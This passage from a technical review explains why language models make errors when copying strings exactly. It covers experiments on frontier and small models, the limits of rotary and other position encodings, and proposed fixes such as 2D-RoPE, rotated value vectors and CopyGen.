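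On ordinary web text, PoPE had lower perplexity than rotary encoding at all three model sizes tested, but the difference was small. At 774 million parameters, perplexity was 15.45 with PoPE and 15.85 with rotary encoding. Language modelling therefore seems to depend much less than the indexing task on separating content from exact distance.

Tolerating altered position numbers also doesn't rule out a positional shortcut. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, studied how small rotary models take the final answer from a written solution to an arithmetic problem. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B usually copied the last number presented as an answer. When Liu added a wrong number after a correct solution, the models answered with the wrong number in 87% to 95% of cases.

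Stretching the position numbers by a factor of 2.5, which changes distances but preserves order, caused no measurable loss of accuracy on 66 problems. Shuffling the steps of a solution lowered accuracy much more, but keeping the step with the answer at the end recovered 93% to 99% of the loss.

The shortcut also depended on content. A wrong number added without wording that presented it as the answer misled Qwen in 45% of cases and Llama in 26%. Larger models were more selective even when the wording was present. Qwen2.5-7B copied the wrong number in about 10% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 5% to 32%, depending on the kind of number.

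## Exact copying by frontier models

A model can copy a string by position, keeping track of how many symbols it has written and fetching the next one from the corresponding place in the input. It can also copy by content, finding an earlier stretch of text that matches what it has just written and continuing from there. Matching works on most text, but the model can continue from the wrong place when the same stretch occurs more than once.

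*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) finds that frontier models make errors when copying strings far shorter than their context windows. It attributes the errors to position encodings that favour matching over finding the right position.

### Copying tests on five models

In June 2026, the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus on three tasks:

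- copying binary strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols with many repeated stretches (50 strings in each of five length ranges)
- copying strings of the letters "a" and "b" in which each letter had a 95% chance of being "a"
- rewriting 200, 300, 400 or 500 sensor readings as a Python list (50 lists of each length), where the readings repeated a cycle of 2 to 10 values

An answer counted as correct only if it had every item in the right order. In the first two tasks, each symbol was a single token for the model being tested, so the errors did not come from a tokenizer merging several symbols into one token.

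The prompts asked for the copy and nothing else, and the published setup mentions no tools, so the results don't show how well these models could copy by writing and running a program. The researchers turned off reasoning for DeepSeek and Qwen and set it to low for Gemini, but they list no reasoning setting for GPT-5.5 or Claude.

Accuracy fell in all five models as the inputs got longer, but length was not the only cause. A further test gave GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen strings of 1,000 letters, each made by repeating a random pattern of 4, 6, 8 or 10 letters and then flipping each letter with probability p. Each repeat of an m-letter pattern stays intact with probability (1 − p)^m, which is about 92% for a 4-letter pattern with 2% of letters flipped and 35% for a 10-letter pattern with 10% flipped. The models copied the strings less accurately when more of the repeats were intact.

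*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with strings made of runs of a single letter, based on 50 trials for each length and level of repetition. Frontier models copied random letters almost perfectly, but when the runs averaged about 100 letters, or the whole string was one letter, they sometimes failed badly, either stopping early or writing far too much.

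The June tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so newer models may copy better. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval scores don't show whether it does, because a model can usually find the right place in ordinary conversation by matching.

### Copying by matching context

Induction heads can do this kind of matching. Take the string 0 1 1 0 1 0, and suppose that a model finds its place by matching the last two symbols it has written. After writing 0 1, it finds that pair twice in the original:

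- at positions 1 and 2, where the next symbol is 1 (correct)
- at positions 4 and 5, where the next symbol is 0 (wrong)

If the model follows the later match, it writes 0, and its last two symbols are then 1 0. That pair also occurs twice, once at positions 3 and 4 and once at the end of the string. The model may therefore stop after only three symbols, or write another 1 and return to the same two possible matches. It could go on writing 0 1 0 1 indefinitely. Frontier models make both kinds of error on repetitive strings.

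Matching three symbols would solve this example, because no group of three occurs twice. The number needed depends on the string. Among 1,000 random lowercase letters, the expected number of matching pairs of five-letter stretches is about 0.04, so five letters almost always identify one place. If the 1,000 letters are instead a repeated 10-letter pattern, even stretches of 990 letters occur twice. When all the letters are the same, matching provides no information about position, and the only difficulty is stopping after the right number of letters.

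A model that copies by matching relies on content in a task that requires position. Similarly, in the counting and matching tests, GPT-5.5 followed matching letters much more reliably than it counted steps. GPT-2 had the opposite fault with the renumbered sentences, where its grammar judgements changed with irrelevant position numbers.

### What small models learn from copying

To study how training produces this behaviour, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on binary strings of up to 100 symbols. They compared rotary encoding, ALiBi, no encoding, and a mixture of rotary and unencoded layers.

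Models trained on strings in which 0 and 1 were equally common copied similar strings perfectly, but did poorly when one symbol was much more common than the other. Random balanced strings contain few long repeats, so matching is usually enough to copy them. Training on unbalanced strings made the models almost perfect on every type of string tested, but only at lengths seen in training. None of the four options generalised reliably to longer strings.

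The researchers then examined attention in a small rotary model trained on unbalanced strings. In the first layer, some attention went to the delimiters, the tokens that mark where the string ends and the copy begins. A model can use these to measure how far it has got. Other attention followed the diagonal pattern typical of matching. In the last layer, the model attended to the correct symbol but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. On strings of more than 100 symbols, attention to the delimiters became irregular and eventually broke down.

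The researchers conclude that the model combines matching with a positional rule tied to the training lengths. That rule is a positional shortcut, so varied data reduced the reliance on matching without producing a general way to copy. Their evidence is attention patterns in selected examples, and they did not disable either mechanism to measure its effect. For the frontier models, they infer the cause from the errors alone. The link to position encoding remains a conjecture for GPT-5.5 and Claude, whose encodings are undisclosed.

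### Why the distance to the source changes

The distance back to the next symbol to copy depends on the length of the string, as in the copying task among the ten reasoning tasks, so looking back a fixed number of places doesn't work. In these experiments, three delimiter tokens separate a string of n symbols from its copy, so the next symbol to copy is n + 2 places before the latest token.

The researchers prove that a one-layer transformer cannot copy every binary string of up to five symbols if position affects its scores only through distance. This covers rotary encoding, ALiBi and no encoding. Four cases show the conflict. The latest token is 0 in all of them, so the head has the same query each time:

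| String | Copied so far | Correct next symbol | Symbol 5 places back | Symbol 7 places back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose attending to a symbol makes the model more likely to write it. The inputs for the two five-symbol strings differ only in the symbols 5 and 7 places back, so the symbol 7 back must have more influence than the one 5 back. For the three-symbol strings, the reverse must hold. The same head cannot meet both requirements. The three-symbol cases also differ in the first symbol of the copy, but that symbol makes the wrong answer more likely, which worsens the conflict.

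A second layer removes this obstacle. The first layer can compute each token's position relative to the delimiters, and the second can use that position to find the source. The researchers prove that a two-layer rotary transformer can copy this way up to a length that depends on the size of its parameters. A model with rotary encoding can therefore represent a correct solution, but training did not produce one that worked at new lengths.

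### 2D-RoPE

The researchers' alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives every token a row number and a column number. The column number rises by one with each token, and a line break starts a new row at column 0. Half of each head's coordinates rotate according to the row and the other half according to the column, so attention scores depend on both the row distance and the column distance between tokens.

In the copying task, two fixed tokens come before the string, and the first delimiter is a line break. The string 0 1 1 0 and its copy then have this layout, where A₁, A₂, B₂ and B₃ are the other fixed tokens:

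| | Column 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | A₁ | A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | line break |
| Row 1 | B₂ | B₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

After the model has copied 0 1, its latest token is in row 1, column 3, and the next source symbol is in row 0, column 4. The source is always one row up and one column to the right of the latest token, however long the string is, so copying becomes a fixed-offset task.

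One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings more than 1,000 times that length. Twelve-layer models with 2D-RoPE also generalised much better than those with standard encodings, though the advantage was less clear.

The researchers prove that a one-layer model with the lowest possible training loss, under a suitable limit on its parameters, will copy strings far longer than those in training. However, the proof assumes more than 10,000 coordinates and training strings of more than 10^16 symbols, so it doesn't directly explain the experimental results.

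### Pretrained models with 2D-RoPE

The researchers also pretrained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the Qwen3 design and a window of 2K tokens. They changed only the position encoding. The hybrid version alternated between rotary and 2D-RoPE layers. They then fine-tuned each model on 200,000 examples of copying unbalanced strings of up to 1K tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent on strings of the same type:

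| Model | Encoding | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | Rotary | 97.2 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Hybrid | 99.6 | 57.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 97.4 | 69.2 | 33.4 | 2.4 |
| 730M | Rotary | 97.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Hybrid | 95.4 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 99.4 | 74.6 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.4B | Rotary | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Hybrid | 100.0 | 73.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| | 2D-RoPE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

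These models had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. After pretraining on 100 billion tokens instead of 15 billion, the 730-million-parameter rotary model still scored 29.2% at 2K, while the 2D-RoPE model rose to 96.3% at 2K and 72.8% at 4K.

2D-RoPE clearly led on this task, but the size of its lead depended on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. At 8K, the largest 2D-RoPE model scored between 14.6% and 99.0% across three learning rates, while the rotary model scored zero at all three.

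The results on more repetitive strings, which the fine-tuning did not include, are less certain because the main results and the appendix give different figures for the same settings. For the largest 2D-RoPE model at 1K, the main results give 100% and the appendix gives 66%. The rotary model scored much lower in both, at 21.6% and 15.5%.

The change had little effect on general ability. At 1.4 billion parameters, the average score on eight ordinary benchmarks was 46.8% with 2D-RoPE and 45.9% with rotary encoding. At 350 million, the scores were 40.4% and 41.4% respectively.

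The researchers also fine-tuned the smallest models to write Python lists of 50 to 150 numbers. The 2D-RoPE model handled lists up to three times as long without error, while the rotary model generalised much less. The 2D-RoPE model did better than all five frontier models, but it had been fine-tuned for the task.

### Dependence on line breaks

The fixed offset exists only if a line break separates the string from its copy. When the researchers used an asterisk instead, 2D-RoPE worked much like ordinary rotary encoding and generalised little, if at all. Copying a passage with several lines should cause a similar problem, because the row distance again depends on the length of the input. Each line's source is at least 10 rows up in a 10-line passage and at least 40 rows up in a 40-line passage.

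A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns the coordinates. From each token's vector, it calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, u and v, and uses them to place the next token:

next column = u · column + v
next row = row + (1 − u)

If u and v are both close to 1, the next token goes one column to the right. If both are close to 0, it starts a new row. Any token can therefore act as a line break, and fractional values allow other layouts. The variant still generalised to longer strings when an asterisk replaced the line break. The researchers leave its use in larger language models to future work.

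### Knowing when to stop

2D-RoPE changes how a model finds the next symbol. Guo and colleagues also study how a model stops at the right point, which is the main difficulty in copying a long run of one letter. They prove that some models cannot do this reliably because computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a total built by repeatedly adding 1 stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds to 256.

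Softmax also adds up one term for each token. In a long enough run of identical tokens, rounding stops the total from changing, and eventually an extra token has no effect on the model's prediction. If the model correctly writes the last letter of a copy past that point, the next input differs only by one more identical letter, so the model makes the same prediction and writes the letter again. It continues until its context window is full.

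The theorem covers models with no position encoding and a version of ALiBi that computes its penalties by repeated addition. It assumes that the computer adds the softmax terms one at a time. For a model without an encoding, it guarantees that predictions stop changing after 2^p repeated tokens per layer, where p is the number of bits. With two layers, the limit is 512 tokens for 8-bit numbers and 131,072 for 16-bit numbers. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee failure on moderately long strings at ordinary precision, and it doesn't cover rotary encoding. In experiments, models with rotary, sinusoidal or directly computed ALiBi encodings still failed on long runs of one letter, even at lengths within the training range.

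Rotary encoding changes how much attention each token receives, but not the value vectors that attention combines. If the source tokens are all the same, so are their value vectors, and moving attention among them doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues therefore rotate the value vectors as well. The vector a token receives when it attends to a delimiter then depends on the distance between them.

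In the trained models, the rotations repeat every 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens. Each rotation gives the remainder when the distance is divided by its period. A distance of 1,000 gives the remainders 0, 6, 10 and 12, and a distance of 1,001 gives 1, 0, 0 and 0. The four remainders together uniquely identify every distance below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005.

A second layer can then compare positions in the source and the copy. If the model has written 300 symbols, it looks up the token 301 places after the start of the source. That token is either the next symbol to copy or the marker that ends the source, in which case the model stops.

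The trained models copied almost perfectly up to a length of about 5,005, well beyond their training lengths, but accuracy on random and moderately repetitive strings then fell sharply. The remainders start to repeat at exactly 5,005, which is good evidence that the models had learned to use them. The method requires designers to choose a maximum length in advance.

### Copying from documents

Models also make errors when copying documents that people use. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and Python code, and random sequences resembling security keys. Models from several families made frequent errors. Some replaced a token in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative, while others continued past the end of the passage. Neither error requires a repetitive source, so ambiguous matches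 are unlikely to explain all copying failures.

In Qwen3-8B, the correct source token usually scored far above every alternative, and errors occurred mainly where the scores were close. Zhang and colleagues used this finding to design CopyGen, an addition that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds the longest recent stretch of output that also appears in the source, proposes the source text that comes next, and checks each token with a learned adjustment to its score. Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, it raised the share of exact copies by an average of about 35% relative to the original rate. CopyGen still finds its place by matching, so a highly repetitive source would give it many possible continuations.
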